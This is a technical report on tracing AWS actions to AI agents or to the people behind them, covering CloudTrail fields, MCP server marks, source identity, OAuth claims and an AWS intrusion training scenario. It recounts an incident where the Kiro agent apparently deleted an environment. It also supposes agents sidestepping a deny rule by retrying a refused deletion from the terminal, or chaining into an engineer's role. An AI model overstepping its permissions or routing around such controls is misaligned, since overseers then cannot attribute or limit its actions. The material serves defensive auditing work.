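CloudTrail could probably establish the sequence of events in December. Deleting and recreating an environment normally produces a series of management events, each of which would include the role session behind it. The free event history kept these events only until about mid-March 2026, so the evidence now depends on whether a trail recorded them. That trail would have to have been set up in AWS's mainland China Regions, because they form a separate partition and a trail covers only its own partition.

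The argument over the cause is harder to settle with logs, because both explanations can be true. The role made the deletion possible, but the agent's plan could still have caused it. Kiro's session history would help show what the engineer approved. "User error" is a fair description if the engineer read and approved a plan that included the deletion, but much less fair if the engineer approved a small fix and Kiro deleted the environment while making it.

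Amazon could also test its claim of coincidence by repeatedly rerunning Kiro's task in a copy of the environment. Frequent deletions would be strong evidence against the claim.

### Events that look like the engineer's

A coding assistant such as Kiro or Claude Code runs on the engineer's computer and usually gets its AWS credentials from there. In a security post on agents, AWS warns that developers often give an assistant the developer's own administrator credentials, a shared development role or even a production role. According to the post, these permissions are broad because a person's judgement normally limits their use. An agent with the same permissions can make thousands of calls in seconds without that judgement.

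This advice does not fit well with Amazon's public reply about Kiro. AWS tells customers to give agents narrower roles than people, which suggests that it considers the risk from agents different, even though any tool could misuse a badly configured role.

The inherited credentials also make it hard for an investigator to tell the engineer's actions from the assistant's. Suppose an engineer at the invoice company is signed in under a role called DeveloperRole, with a terminal in one window and Kiro in another. The engineer deletes a file by typing an AWS command. A minute later, Kiro runs the same command to delete another file. The two CloudTrail events have the same role, session name, access key ID, network address and client software. They differ only in the file name, the time, and the request and event IDs.

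The timing of calls can hint at whether the engineer or the agent made them. Forty deletions in two seconds are too fast for someone typing each command, but they might have come from a script that the engineer started. An agent that waits for a model's reply before each call can also work at roughly a person's pace. The assistant's own history, if it keeps one, is better evidence, but it may be stored on the engineer's laptop, where both the engineer and the agent could change it.

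### The AWS MCP Server's mark

AWS's answer is to have coding agents make their calls through the AWS MCP Server, a service it hosts that marks those calls. AWS launched a preview at its re:Invent conference in December 2025, shortly before the Cost Explorer incident, and made the server generally available on 6 May 2026 (AWS, 2026). Neither side has said whether Kiro was using it in December.

When Kiro works this way, it sends the server a tool call containing the AWS operation to run. The server checks the engineer's credentials, then uses them to send the request to S3 or another service. The server doesn't have a more powerful role of its own. According to AWS, the engineer needs the same permissions as for a direct call.

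The server adds two context keys, which are facts about a request that an IAM policy can test:

- `aws:ViaAWSMCPService` is true when the request came through any MCP server that AWS manages.
- `aws:CalledViaAWSMCP` contains the particular server's name, such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`. AWS has separate servers for some of its other services.

AWS adds the keys itself, so the caller can't fake them. With the first key, the company can let engineers delete invoices and stop their agents from doing so through the server, even though both use one role:

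```json
{
  "Effect": "Deny",
  "Action": "s3:DeleteObject",
  "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::invoices/*",
  "Condition": { "Bool": { "aws:ViaAWSMCPService": "true" } }
}
```

Testing the key for `true` is safer than testing it for `false`. The AWS IAM reference page describes the key as false on direct calls but also lists it as available only on calls through an MCP server, and the security post describes it as absent on other calls. If the key is absent on direct calls, a rule that allows deletion only when it is `false` would block the engineers' own deletions.

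An example rule in an earlier AWS post has a related fault. It is meant to block calls to EKS, the AWS service for running containers, when they come through the wrong MCP server. The rule blocks a call if the server's name doesn't equal the permitted one. IAM treats that condition as met when the request contains no server name, so the rule would also block an engineer's direct calls. The later post adds a check that the request came through an MCP server.

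Companies that tried the preview should look at their old policies too. Rules that blocked the server by denying `aws-mcp:InvokeMcp` no longer do anything.

### Reading AWS's sample event

The context keys are for policies and don't appear in AWS's sample CloudTrail event, so an investigator who searches the log for `ViaAWSMCPService` may find nothing. The investigator can instead recognize the agent's call by the server's name, which appears in three ordinary fields. The sample records an agent reading a file from S3. The right-hand column below gives the values to expect if the engineer had read the same file from the command line.

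| Field | Agent, through the server | Engineer, directly |
|---|---|---|
| Role and session in `arn` | `DeveloperRole/developer-session` | The same |
| `eventName` | `GetObject` | The same |
| `invokedBy` | `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` | Absent |
| `sourceIPAddress` | `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` | The laptop's network address |
| `userAgent` | `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com` | The AWS command line tool |
| `eventCategory` | `Data` | The same |

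`invokedBy` is the best of the three fields to search on, since `userAgent` is only a hint on direct calls. However, the server's name replaces the laptop's address, so if someone stole the engineer's credentials and used them through the server, this event alone would look like the engineer's assistant at work.

With the trail's files in S3, the investigator can separate the calls with a query in Athena. This one takes a single session and labels each S3 request by its route:

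```sql
SELECT eventtime, eventname, errorcode,
  json_extract_scalar(requestparameters, '$.key') AS file,
  CASE
    WHEN useridentity.invokedby LIKE '%-mcp.amazonaws.com'
      THEN 'MCP server'
    WHEN useridentity.invokedby IS NULL
      THEN 'direct'
    ELSE 'other AWS service'
  END AS route
FROM cloudtrail_logs
WHERE useridentity.arn =
  'arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/DeveloperRole/developer-session'
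  AND eventsource = 's3.amazonaws.com'
  AND eventtime BETWEEN '2026-11-10T10:00:00Z' AND '2026-11-10T11:00:00Z'
ORDER BY eventtime;
```

With the deletion rule in place, it might return these invented rows:

| Time | Operation | File | Error | Route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | GetObject | `2024/q1.csv` | | MCP server |
| 10:02:19 | DeleteObject | `2024/q1.csv` | AccessDenied | MCP server |
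| 10:02:31 | DeleteObject | `2024/q1.csv` | | direct |

The first two requests came through the server, so they are very likely the agent's. The engineer could have typed the third after seeing the refusal, or the agent could have sent it, because coding assistants can usually run terminal commands too. Twelve seconds is enough time for either. The investigator needs the assistant's history to tell which one sent it. A company could reasonably set an alarm for this pattern, in which a marked request is refused and an unmarked one then succeeds.

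The `invokedBy` field is good evidence that a call went through agent tooling, but it doesn't show who decided to make the call. The engineer may have dictated the exact command to Kiro, or a script with the engineer's credentials may have connected to the server without any model involved. If the field is missing, that is poor evidence that a person made the call.

### The tool call and its session

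The event for the S3 request doesn't include what the agent asked the server to do. The server records that in a separate event. In the sample event on AWS's logging page, the event name is `CallTool`, the event type is `AwsMcpEvent` and the method is `call_aws`, the tool for calling AWS operations. The page also mentions a `CallReadWriteTool` action, so a search should probably cover both names. Tool names in the log lack the `aws___` prefix that the engineer sees in the assistant.

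A `CallTool` event can hold more than CloudTrail normally records. Its request parameters are an exact copy of what the agent sent, unlike those in the AgentCore Gateway's events, and its response field can include the text that the tool returned. This makes the event useful but also sensitive, because any secret in a command would end up in the log.

It also has a `sourceIPAddress` field. AWS leaves the value blank in the sample, but this field is the most likely place to find the laptop's IP address, which the S3 event lacks.

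One tool call can produce many requests. AWS explains that the server can run Python scripts for the agent, and a single script could delete a thousand files from S3. The investigator would have one `CallTool` event, which should contain the script, and a thousand S3 events. AWS's samples don't show an ID shared by the two kinds of event, so the investigator may have to match them by role session, operation and time.

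The MCP session ID groups the tool calls of one connection between an assistant and the server. The sample ID ends in Base64 text that decodes to `arn:aws:iam::123456789012:developer`, which contains an account number and what looks like a user's name. If real IDs follow this pattern, they help with attribution but are not anonymous when logs are shared.

The field may change or disappear. According to thenote.app's *MCP went stateless*, which summarises an AWS post, the MCP standard dropped its session header on 28 July 2026. AWS's sample uses a 2024 version of the standard. A company that relies on the session ID should check that its newer assistants still produce one.

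Agents can now move between roles more easily. Since 5 June, AWS has let an agent choose a different profile, and so a different account or role, for each command (AWS, 2026). Previously, the engineer had to stop the assistant, change the credentials and restart the server. One run can now leave events in several accounts, so a query that covers one role session would return only some of that run's events.

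AWS logs an agent's calls only to tools that require credentials, so it doesn't log searches of AWS's documentation, which require none. If Kiro deleted an environment after misreading a help page, investigators couldn't tell from the log which page it had read.

### Tracing a call back to a sign-in

Since July 2026 an assistant can also connect to the server through OAuth, a standard that lets a person authorise a program to act for them without giving it a password. In the usual sequence AWS describes, Kiro opens a browser, the engineer signs in to AWS and approves a consent page, and AWS issues an access token that lasts an hour. A second token renews it for up to 12 hours.

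CloudTrail records the approval as `AuthorizeOAuth2Access` and each new token as `CreateOAuth2Token`. Both are management events in AWS's samples, so CloudTrail should log them by default. Requests made with the token include a sign-in session identifier, `aws:SignInSessionArn`.

An investigator can trace a suspicious request back to the event that recorded the engineer's approval. The request's sign-in identifier also appears in the `CreateOAuth2Token` event, which contains a client ID for the assistant. In AWS's samples, the approval event has the client ID but no sign-in identifier, so the investigator has to find it using the client ID and the engineer's role session. The approval event also contains the address to which AWS sent the engineer back after sign-in. For some assistants this address identifies the program, such as an address on claude.ai, but for an assistant on the engineer's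 own machine it is only a local address.

If the engineer has already signed in to AWS, the new authorisation can reuse that session. The same identifier could then cover both the engineer's work in the AWS console and the agent's work through the server, so the investigator would still need `invokedBy` to tell them apart.

Revoking an agent's renewal token leaves its current access token valid for up to an hour, so an agent that is deleting files could continue for that long. AWS recommends a policy that denies every request with the affected sign-in identifier. This should work immediately, but it might also lock out the engineer who is trying to repair the damage.

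OAuth has two other gaps. An automated agent can use its existing AWS credentials to get a token without a browser or consent page, so there may be no approval to find. OAuth also doesn't support switching accounts within a session. Engineers who want to do that have to connect with ordinary AWS credentials, so these runs, which are the hardest to follow, have no link to an OAuth approval.

### Where the mark is missing

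AWS states that calls made through its MCP servers count as data events, and `CallTool` is a data event too. Data events are still off by default, according to AWS's *Logging data events*. According to the MCP logging page, the server's activity is visible in the free event history, but that history doesn't include data events, so a company shouldn't count on finding tool calls there.

It isn't clear whether AWS's statement applies to every call. The sample doesn't settle this, because reading a file from S3 is a data event by any route. Deleting a whole bucket is normally a management event, and CloudTrail usually classes an event by its operation, not its route. But if the statement does apply to every call, an agent that deleted a bucket through the server would leave no event by default, even though an engineer who typed the same command would leave one. A company can find out by having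 its agent create and delete an empty test bucket through the server, then looking for the events.

The automatic mark also covers only the MCP servers that AWS hosts. Many companies host MCP servers themselves, including open-source ones that AWS publishes. A developer has to change the code of these servers so that they assume a role with session tags marking the session as an agent's. The tags appear in the AssumeRole event, and an investigator has to trace the session from that event to its later requests. The company's own code adds the tags, so their reliability depends on that code.

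The largest gap is the terminal. When an assistant runs an AWS command there, or a Python script on the laptop, the request goes directly to AWS with the engineer's credentials. AWS acknowledges this and advises companies to use MCP servers where possible and to consider removing general-purpose tools such as the terminal. An agent that only answers questions about invoices can work without a terminal, but a coding assistant that can't run commands isn't much use. The mark is also lost when the agent passes work to a program with its own role.

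Giving the assistant its own role makes its actions easier to attribute, because the role's name appears in the event whichever route the request takes. AWS recommends this and shows how to name the role's profile in the MCP server's settings. Those settings apply only to the server, so commands in the terminal will probably still use the engineer's usual profile. To cover those commands too, the engineer has to start the whole assistant under its own role, ideally on a machine or in a container with no other AWS credentials.

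OAuth could have a similar effect, because the assistant never sees the AWS credentials inside its token. If the laptop holds no other AWS credentials, an AWS command run in the terminal should fail.

If all the engineers' assistants share one agent role, CloudTrail will show that an agent deleted a file but not whose agent it was. Each engineer's assistant therefore needs its own session under that role, with a session name or source identity that identifies the engineer.

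## One role shared by many users: the AWS FinOps Agent

AWS marks sessions in roughly this way in its FinOps Agent, which answers questions about a company's AWS bill, recommends savings and investigates sudden rises in cost. FinOps is the industry's word for managing cloud spending. AWS launched the agent in June 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *AWS launches FinOps agent for AI cost governance* (2026) described its purpose as cost governance and real-time detection of unusual spending. The documentation still labels it a preview. Users ask it questions in a web application, and they all act through the same IAM role.

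### Two roles and a stamp

The FinOps service uses two roles, which AWS's setup guide calls the operator role and the agent role. It assumes the operator role to carry out what people do in the web application, such as sending a message or creating a task, and the agent role to fetch the billing data, recommendations and usage figures it needs for an answer.

Suppose Ana, a finance manager at the invoice company, asks why storage costs rose on Tuesday. CloudTrail should then contain something like these invented entries:

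| Time | Event | Role | `sourceIdentity` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02:05 | CreateTurn | FinOpsAgentOperatorRole | AIDAEXAMPLEANA |
| 10:02:08 | GetCostAndUsage | FinOpsAgentRole | AIDAEXAMPLEANA |
| 10:02:11 | LookupEvents | FinOpsAgentRole | AIDAEXAMPLEANA |

The last column holds Ana's unique IAM identifier. According to AWS's *Monitoring and observability*, the service attaches it to its sessions under both roles, so an investigator can filter on `userIdentity.sessionContext.sourceIdentity` to find every action Ana triggered. In the third row, the agent searches CloudTrail for the change behind the higher bill, so its own searches also appear in the log the investigator is reading.

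Without the stamp, Ana's rows would look like any other user's. This is the shared-role gap. The role's name would narrow the search only to the people who can use it, and the AssumeRole event wouldn't narrow it further, because the FinOps service opens the session no matter who is asking.

CloudTrail logs the FinOps operations as management events, so they appear in the free event history. That history can't be filtered by source identity, so the investigator has to download the events or query a trail.

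### What the trust policy must allow

Both roles use the same trust policy. For the invoice company it would have these values:

| Part of the policy | Value |
|---|---|
| Who may use the role | `finops-agent.amazonaws.com` |
| What that service may do | `sts:AssumeRole` and `sts:SetSourceIdentity` |
| For which account | `111122223333` |
| For which agents | `arn:aws:finops-agent:*:111122223333:agentspace/*` |

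`sts:AssumeRole` lets the service take on the role, and `sts:SetSourceIdentity` lets it add the user's identifier. If an administrator writes the policy by hand and leaves out `sts:SetSourceIdentity`, the agent still works, but its events have no source identity. AWS's *Monitor and control actions taken with assumed roles* explains that elsewhere in AWS, a caller who tries to set a source identity without this permission gets an error. With this agent, nobody might notice the omission until an investigation, so it is worth asking the agent one question after setup and checking that the resulting events include a source identity.

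The `agentspace/*` at the end lets any FinOps agent in the account use the role. This shouldn't matter by default, since agents share no data, resources or permissions, according to AWS's guide to creating an agent. But an administrator can supply existing roles instead. If two agents get the same pair of roles, source identity still identifies the user, but AWS doesn't document any field that identifies the agent. The administrator can restrict a role to one agent by replacing the asterisk with that agent's ID, but only after creating the agent, because it has no ID before then.

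A larger problem may be that the identifier doesn't distinguish between people who share a role. AWS explains that it begins with `AIDA` for IAM users and `AROA` for assumed roles. An `AROA` identifier belongs to the role. In ordinary events the session name follows it after a colon, but a source identity can't contain a colon, so the stamp probably holds only the role's identifier. Companies that use IAM Identity Center, AWS's sign-in service for staff, typically give everyone with the same job the same role in an account. Ana and Ben could then have the same stamp. AWS recommends Identity Center for all human operators, so this could affect many of the companies that follow its advice.

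AWS's page on assumed roles adds that CloudTrail doesn't capture source identity when an AWS service or a service-linked role (one that belongs to an AWS service) acts for someone who signed in through an outside or company login. The FinOps page doesn't mention this exception. If someone who signs in that way asks the agent a test question, the resulting CloudTrail log should show whether the exception applies.

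A company should repeat the test from time to time because the permissions are changing quickly. AWS's *FinOpsAgentAgentPolicy* (2026) dates the agent role's policy to 3 June and its fifth version to 2 October. *AWSFinOpsAgentServiceRolePolicy* (2026), on the policy-tracking site IAMTrail, lists another policy from 20 November with 239 actions across 41 services, compared with about 80 actions in the setup guide. This newer policy's name follows AWS's usual pattern for service-linked roles. If the agent starts using a service-linked role, the exception could start to apply.

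### What stays out of CloudTrail

CloudTrail doesn't log the agent's reasoning, tool calls or conversations. AWS keeps these in what it calls the agent's internal journal system. CloudTrail does log the resulting AWS requests, so the investigator can see that Ana sent a message and that the agent fetched cost data three seconds later, but Ana's question is only in the journal.

The FinOps agent can manage its own automation rules but otherwise mostly reads, so the likely misuse is someone using it to see information they shouldn't. The documented policy lets the agent query any CloudWatch log group in the account, which could include another agent's logged prompts. If the FinOps agent searched the personnel agent's log while working for Ana, there should be a StartQuery event with her identifier. The investigator would need the journal to find out whether she asked for the search or the agent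 ran it on its own while explaining a bill.

AWS writes that CloudTrail captures all calls to the service, but its list of logged operations omits several that the operator role allows, including `GetTurn` and `DeleteArtifact`. If it matters who deleted a cost report, an administrator can delete one and check whether CloudTrail records it. The list includes `AcceptAgentRequest` and `RejectAgentRequest`, which seem to record a user's answer when the agent asks for approval.

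Some runs may have no user to record. The agent can start an investigation by itself when AWS detects unusual spending, and the setup guide describes the source identity only for people using the web application. So an investigator who finds an event without a source identity can't immediately tell whether an automation ran or the trust policy was wrong.

### Three users and two agents

A company that builds its own agents can add more marks. Suppose the invoice company has two, `invoice-helper` and an archiving agent called `tidy-up`. Ana, Ben and Chloe can use both. One backend program assumes a role called FinanceAgents for all of them, much as the FinOps service does. A file disappears from the invoice bucket, data events are on, and the DeleteObject event contains this:

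```json
"userIdentity": {
  "type": "AssumedRole",
  "arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/FinanceAgents/backend",
  "sessionContext": {
    "sessionIssuer": { "type": "Role", "userName": "FinanceAgents" }
  }
}
```

Any of three people could have been using either of two agents, which makes six possible pairs. The AssumeRole event can be traced only as far as the backend.

Now suppose the backend had set a source identity for each user. The event would have one more line inside `sessionContext`:

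```json
"sourceIdentity": "ben"
```

That leaves two pairs, Ben with `invoice-helper` and Ben with `tidy-up`. If the backend had also used each agent's name as the session name, the `arn` would settle which:

```json
"arn": "arn:aws:sts::111122223333:assumed-role/FinanceAgents/tidy-up"
```

| Marks in use | End of `arn` | `sourceIdentity` | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | `FinanceAgents/backend` | Absent | 6 |
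| Source identity | `FinanceAgents/backend` | `ben` | 2 |
| Session name | `FinanceAgents/tidy-up` | Absent | 3 |
| Both | `FinanceAgents/tidy-up` | `ben` | 1 |

The saving grows with the company. With 200 users and ten agents there are 2,000 pairs, and source identity cuts them to ten.

If the agents also run on a schedule, without a user request, there are two more candidates, making eight in all. The backend should write a value such as `scheduled` for those runs, because a blank field could otherwise mean either a scheduled run or a bug.

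The remaining pair is only as reliable as the backend, which writes both values. The mistake to worry about is reusing one user's session for another. Suppose the backend caches the credentials from Ben's session to save time and uses them a minute later for Chloe. CloudTrail then attributes Chloe's deletion to Ben, and nothing in the event looks wrong. Even when the backend works properly, the event shows only that it opened the session for Ben, not that Ben asked to delete the file.

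### Comparing the marks

The four ways to tell agents and users apart under IAM are session names, source identity, session tags and a separate role for each agent. Their differences matter during an investigation, especially when one role session assumes another role (role chaining).

| | Session name | Session tags | Source identity | Role per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it? | The program that assumes the role | That program, or the login system | That program, or the login system | An administrator |
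| Can the caller falsify it? | Yes, unless a policy restricts the value | Yes, unless a policy restricts the value | At the start, unless a policy restricts the value; never afterwards | No, but any program that may assume the role can act under its name |
| Where does it appear? | Every event in the session | The event that opened the session | The opening event and every later one | Every event in the session |
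| Does it survive role chaining? | No, the caller gives a new name | Only if the caller made it transitive | Yes | No, the new role's name replaces it |

AWS prevents a source identity from being changed once it is set, but doesn't check that it is true. If the caller is a person, an administrator can write a policy that accepts only that person's own user name. That doesn't work for a backend, which has to be able to set any of its users' names. A policy could limit the backend to Ana, Ben and Chloe, but it would still accept Ben's name on Chloe's request. The AWS MCP Server's mark is more reliable in this respect because AWS adds it, but it doesn't identify the user.

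Session tags can hold more than the other marks. A session can have up to 50 tags, with values of up to 256 characters, according to AWS's page on session tags. A session name or source identity is limited to 64 characters. A company could use tags to record the agent's version, the team and the ticket number. But an investigator normally has to find the event that opened the session to read them. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP02 Separate agent and human user permission*, part of its guidance for agents, suggests that tags also appear in some later management events. AWS's reference for the `userIdentity` block has no field for them, so it is safer not to rely on finding them there.

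Suppose `tidy-up` has a session with the source identity `ben` and chains roles by using that session to assume the role StorageMaintenance. CloudTrail records later deletions under StorageMaintenance and the new session name `tidy-up` chose. Of the first session's details, only the source identity `ben` appears in those events, and AWS would refuse the request if `tidy-up` tried to change it to `ana` when assuming the role. The old role and session names are in the `userIdentity` block of the AssumeRole event that connects the two sessions. A tag on the first session is lost unless `tidy-up` made it transitive.

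Adding source identity to an existing agent could make it fail halfway through a task. When the first session has a source identity, the first role's permissions policy and the second role's trust policy must both allow `sts:SetSourceIdentity`, or AWS won't let the agent assume the second role. AWS recommends testing the change outside production first. People also can't use the console to switch to a role that requires a source identity.

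### Several tasks in one session

All of these marks apply to a whole session. If Ben gives `tidy-up` ten jobs in a morning and it does them all in one 12-hour session, every event has the same role, session name and source identity. CloudTrail shows that `tidy-up` deleted a file during a session opened for Ben, but not which of the ten jobs led to the deletion. That information has to come from the agent's own log or its AgentCore trace.

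The obvious fix is to start a new session for each task, with a task number in its name, such as `tidy-up.t-4821`. That takes one extra AssumeRole call per task, which seems like little overhead. A hosted agent already runs under a role session, so assuming another role counts as chaining, and AWS limits chained sessions to one hour. A three-hour task therefore needs at least three sessions, all with the same task number. The number shouldn't reveal anything private, because if the agent works in another company's account, that company's logs will contain the session name.

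The agent's first session must have no source identity for this to work with several users. If that session already has Ben's name, the agent can't use it to open one for Chloe, because the source identity can't change along the chain.

Attributing actions is harder when an agent works for several people at once. The OpenID Foundation develops login standards, and its whitepaper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) notes that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a group in a chat channel. CloudTrail has the same limitation because source identity holds only one value. If Ana asks `tidy-up` in a shared channel to clear old files and Ben replies that it should include last quarter's, recording either name alone would be misleading. The company could instead set source identity to an identifier for the conversation and store the messages elsewhere.

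### One agent instructing another

Suppose Chloe asks `invoice-helper` to free some space, and it tells `tidy-up` to delete a folder. The event correctly shows `tidy-up` as the agent that requested the deletion, but the investigator also needs to know that `invoice-helper` gave the instruction and that Chloe made the original request.

AWS's guidance covers two cases. If `invoice-helper` assumes `tidy-up`'s role directly, it should put its own identifier in the session name so that each event contains both agents' names. Source identity would also carry over. If the agents instead exchange messages through AgentCore, each runs under its own execution role. Without a role chain, no AssumeRole event links them, and Chloe's identifier isn't passed on. AWS recommends including a shared correlation ID in the messages, but that ID reaches CloudTrail only if `tidy-up` puts it somewhere CloudTrail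 records, such as the name of a new session.

Longer chains don't fit well into these fields. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviews 89 sources and describes five layers of authority: the user, the company that operates the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tools they call. CloudTrail has a natural place for the user (source identity), the company (the account number) and the tool (the service and operation). The main agent and all the sub-agents have to share the role name and a 64-character session name, which is enough for two agents and perhaps three.

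Surapani and colleagues also point out that delegation can branch and merge. If `tidy-up` combines requests from two other agents into one deletion, there is no single parent to put in the name. They found few documented deployments in which every consequential action can be reliably traced to a person, stays within what that person delegated, and can be challenged afterwards.

### Tokens that name the user and the agent

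South's whitepaper argues that agents should stop acting as if they were the user, because this leaves nobody clearly accountable. The proposed remedy is a token that identifies both. OAuth already has a field for this, the `act` claim, short for actor:

```json
{
  "sub": "ben",
  "act": { "sub": "tidy-up" }
}
```

Here `sub` is the user whose authority the agent is using, and `act` is the agent. The login server signs the token, so `tidy-up` can present it but can't replace Ben with Chloe. This is better than a source identity set by the backend, and it also works with services outside AWS. The standard behind the claim allows one `act` inside another, so the token could also list `invoice-helper` if that agent had passed on the job. The token still wouldn't show which of Ben's ten jobs was under way. South adds that no clear mechanism yet exists for narrowing permissions as one agent delegates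 to the next.

An agent can exchange such a token for role credentials by calling `AssumeRoleWithWebIdentity`. AWS's reference for the logged event lists the token's issuer, an application ID and a user ID, but no field for an actor. The event would probably identify Ben but not `tidy-up`.

A company can work around this by registering each agent as a separate application with its login server, so that the application ID identifies the agent. Or it can have the login server copy the names into other claims that AWS does read, with Ben as the source identity and `tidy-up` as a transitive session tag. The agent can't alter these claims either, because the login server signs them with the rest of the token.

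AWS has its own schemes for carrying both identities. AgentCore can verify a user's token and issue the agent a new one that includes the user's details. Another pattern uses Cognito, AWS's login service for applications, and puts the agent in `sub` and the user in a claim called `onBehalfOf`. The AgentCore Gateway copies `sub` into its CloudTrail events, so that field could hold a person under one scheme and an agent under the other. An investigator has to know which scheme the company used before interpreting `sub`. CloudTrail also has its own `onBehalfOf` field, which holds an Identity Center user's ID and isn't a copy of the Cognito claim.

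For staff who sign in through Identity Center, the sessions described in AWS's *Identity-enhanced IAM role sessions* seem better than any of these options. In these sessions, CloudTrail logs the person's user ID with every action the role takes. AWS signs and encrypts the statement that carries the ID, so an agent can't forge it. If each agent also has its own role, every event identifies both the person and the agent. This doesn't help with customers or other users who have no Identity Center account.

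AWS may soon change this. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* (2026) reported on 2 December that AWS had previewed identities for individual agents at its re:Invent conference. It is too early to know what those identities will add to CloudTrail events, or whether older agents will have to adopt them.

### Whether separate roles are worth the trouble

AWS recommends a separate role for each type of agent, with a name such as `agent-role-tidy-up` and a tag marking it as an agent role. It also recommends an organization-wide rule that stops agents from assuming roles meant for people. Without that rule, an agent could switch from its own role to an engineer's, and its later events would appear under that role's name.

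The main objection is the amount of work. A company with 12 agents in five accounts would have 60 roles, each with a trust policy and a permissions policy, so 120 policies to write and review. A neglected policy can itself be a risk. AWS also limits the number of IAM resources in an account. Giving each of 200 employees a separate role for each agent in each account would mean 12,000 roles, which is too many to manage, so source identity is a much better way to record the person.

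An alternative that takes less work is to keep one role and narrow its permissions for each session. AWS's security post on agents describes session policies, which a program attaches when it assumes a role and which can only remove permissions. These policies limit what each tool can do without requiring more roles. But the shared role's name doesn't identify who acted, so attribution depends on every developer setting session names correctly.

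That dependence is the best argument for separate roles. Each event includes the role's name even if the developer forgot about logging, and a caller can't change that name. Separate permissions can also rule out an agent without a source identity or session name. If `invoice-helper` had had its own read-only role, the investigator could have immediately ruled it out as the source of the deletion.

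Having 60 roles seems worthwhile for agents that can delete data, spend money or change permissions, particularly if the company creates the roles from a template. Several read-only agents with the same permissions could reasonably share a role as long as the program that starts them sets the session names. Sub-agents that exist for a few minutes will mostly have to share a role too, because an administrator can't create and review one in that time.

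## Investigating misuse event by event: an AWS training scenario

A separate role helps attribute actions only while its credentials stay with the program AWS issued them to. In part 2 of AWS's incident response guide, an intruder takes a web server's credentials and uses them to access a model on Amazon Bedrock.

This is a teaching scenario, although AWS calls the guide's scenarios "real-world". Its events have placeholder account numbers and machine IDs, and one event comes with questions for the reader to answer. AWS describes the intruder only as a "threat actor", not as an AI agent, but the method applies to agents too.

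The server runs on EC2 under a role called `webdev`. Programs on an EC2 server get the role's credentials from a local metadata service, and version 1 of that service (IMDSv1) returns them in response to a plain request. The web application has a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make the server send requests, and the intruder uses it to get the credentials. CloudTrail doesn't record this step because the request goes to the metadata service, not an AWS API.

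### 15:53:49 UTC: a refused CreateUser request

In the first event, someone using the `webdev` role asks IAM to create a user called `adm1n`, with the digit 1 in place of the letter i. The spelling suggests an attempt to pass for an administrator. The `errorCode` is `AccessDenied`, so the event proves that someone with valid credentials for the role made the request and that AWS refused it.

The session name is the server's instance ID, which tells the responders which machine to examine. Newer events may also have an `inScopeOf` block, which identifies the instance that received the credentials. Classmethod's *Trying Out the New "UserIdentity Filtering" Feature in CloudTrail Network Activity Events* shows this block in an event from July 2026. The block is better evidence than the session name because AWS fills it in and a caller can't make it up.

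The event also has `ec2RoleDelivery` set to `1.0`, which the guide treats as confirmation of the request forgery. According to AWS's field reference, the value means only that IMDSv1 supplied the credentials. The web application's normal requests could have the same value, so evidence of the forgery has to come from the web server's logs. The reference puts this field inside `sessionContext`, while the guide prints it outside, so a query that follows the guide's layout may find nothing.

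### 15:59:29 UTC: a console sign-in

Almost six minutes later, the same role session signs in to the AWS console from 75.3.231.105, using a browser on Windows, and `ConsoleLogin` has the value `Success`. There is no obvious reason for a web server to open the console in a browser, so this is probably the clearest sign of misuse among the four events.

The guide gives more weight to `MFAUsed`, which is `No`, and attributes much of what follows to the missing second factor. But AWS's page on sign-in events says the field can be `Yes` only for an IAM user or the account's root user. So it would also be `No` for an engineer who used a second factor with the company's login system and then entered AWS through a role.

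An investigator should also look for a GetSigninToken event just before the sign-in. It contains the access key ID of the original credentials and sometimes a new one for the console session, so a search for the original key alone could miss the activity in that session. The guide doesn't include such an event.

### 17:20:00 UTC: a list of models

The next event is a ListFoundationModels request, in which the caller requested a list of the models Bedrock offered in the Region us-east-2. It came about 80 minutes after the sign-in (the guide gives "nearly two hours"). `sessionCredentialFromConsole` is `true`, so the credentials came from a console session. It was probably the session from the earlier sign-in, because the source addresses match.

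The event also has a `tlsDetails` block. According to AWS's record reference, the presence of both fields means the caller used an external client. The intruder may therefore have taken credentials from the console session and used them in another program. The `userAgent` field would help here, but the guide omits it from this event.

The guide describes the move from us-east-1 to us-east-2 as almost certainly a deliberate attempt to escape monitoring. IAM events are weak evidence for this because, according to AWS's advice on finding user activity, CloudTrail logs them only in us-east-1. The CreateUser event would therefore show that Region wherever the intruder was working. The Region of a sign-in event can also depend on the address the browser used. The intruder might have worked in us-east-2 from the start, or gone there to use a particular model. Evasion would be more likely if the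 company's monitoring was weaker in us-east-2 and the intruder had first checked several Regions.

### 17:25:48 UTC: a call to a model

The last event is a Converse request to Amazon's Nova Pro model. Its `additionalEventData` lists 944 input tokens and 126 output tokens, which is good evidence that the model answered. The input was probably under 4 KB, about a page and a half of text. It could have been a harmless test or a page of customer records, and only the model invocation log could show which.

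The guide suggests using `readOnly` to separate read events from actions, and it counts Converse as an action. Relying on this field is risky for model calls because, in AWS's Bedrock samples, it is `false` for an InvokeModel request but `true` for the extra event that follows a streamed reply.

### What ties the events together

The guide says that the role, the source address and the credential-delivery value connect the events. The events it prints support only part of this:

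| | 15:53:49 | 15:59:29 | 17:20:00 | 17:25:48 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | CreateUser | ConsoleLogin | ListFoundationModels | Converse |
| Role and session | `webdev`, instance ID | Same | Same | Same |
| Source address | Not shown | 75.3.231.105 | 75.3.231.105 | Not shown |
| Source of credentials | IMDSv1 | Not shown | Console session | Not shown |
| Access key ID | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

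Only the role and session name link all four events. The Converse call probably belongs with the list request, since it came less than six minutes later in the same Region, but an investigator should check the full event for the source IP address.

The server's next set of credentials would have the same role and session name, so the repeated role doesn't confirm that the intruder reused one set, contrary to the guide's claim. Matching access key IDs would prove reuse, and the GetSigninToken event would explain any change in the ID.

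### Reading refused calls

AWS refuses a request either because a policy forbids it (an explicit denial) or because no policy allows it (an implicit denial). AWS's *Troubleshoot access denied error messages* explains how to tell them apart from the `errorMessage`:

| End of the message | Reason for the refusal | Possible meaning for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| "because no identity-based policy allows" the action | Nobody gave the role this permission | The agent went outside its job, or its setup is incomplete |
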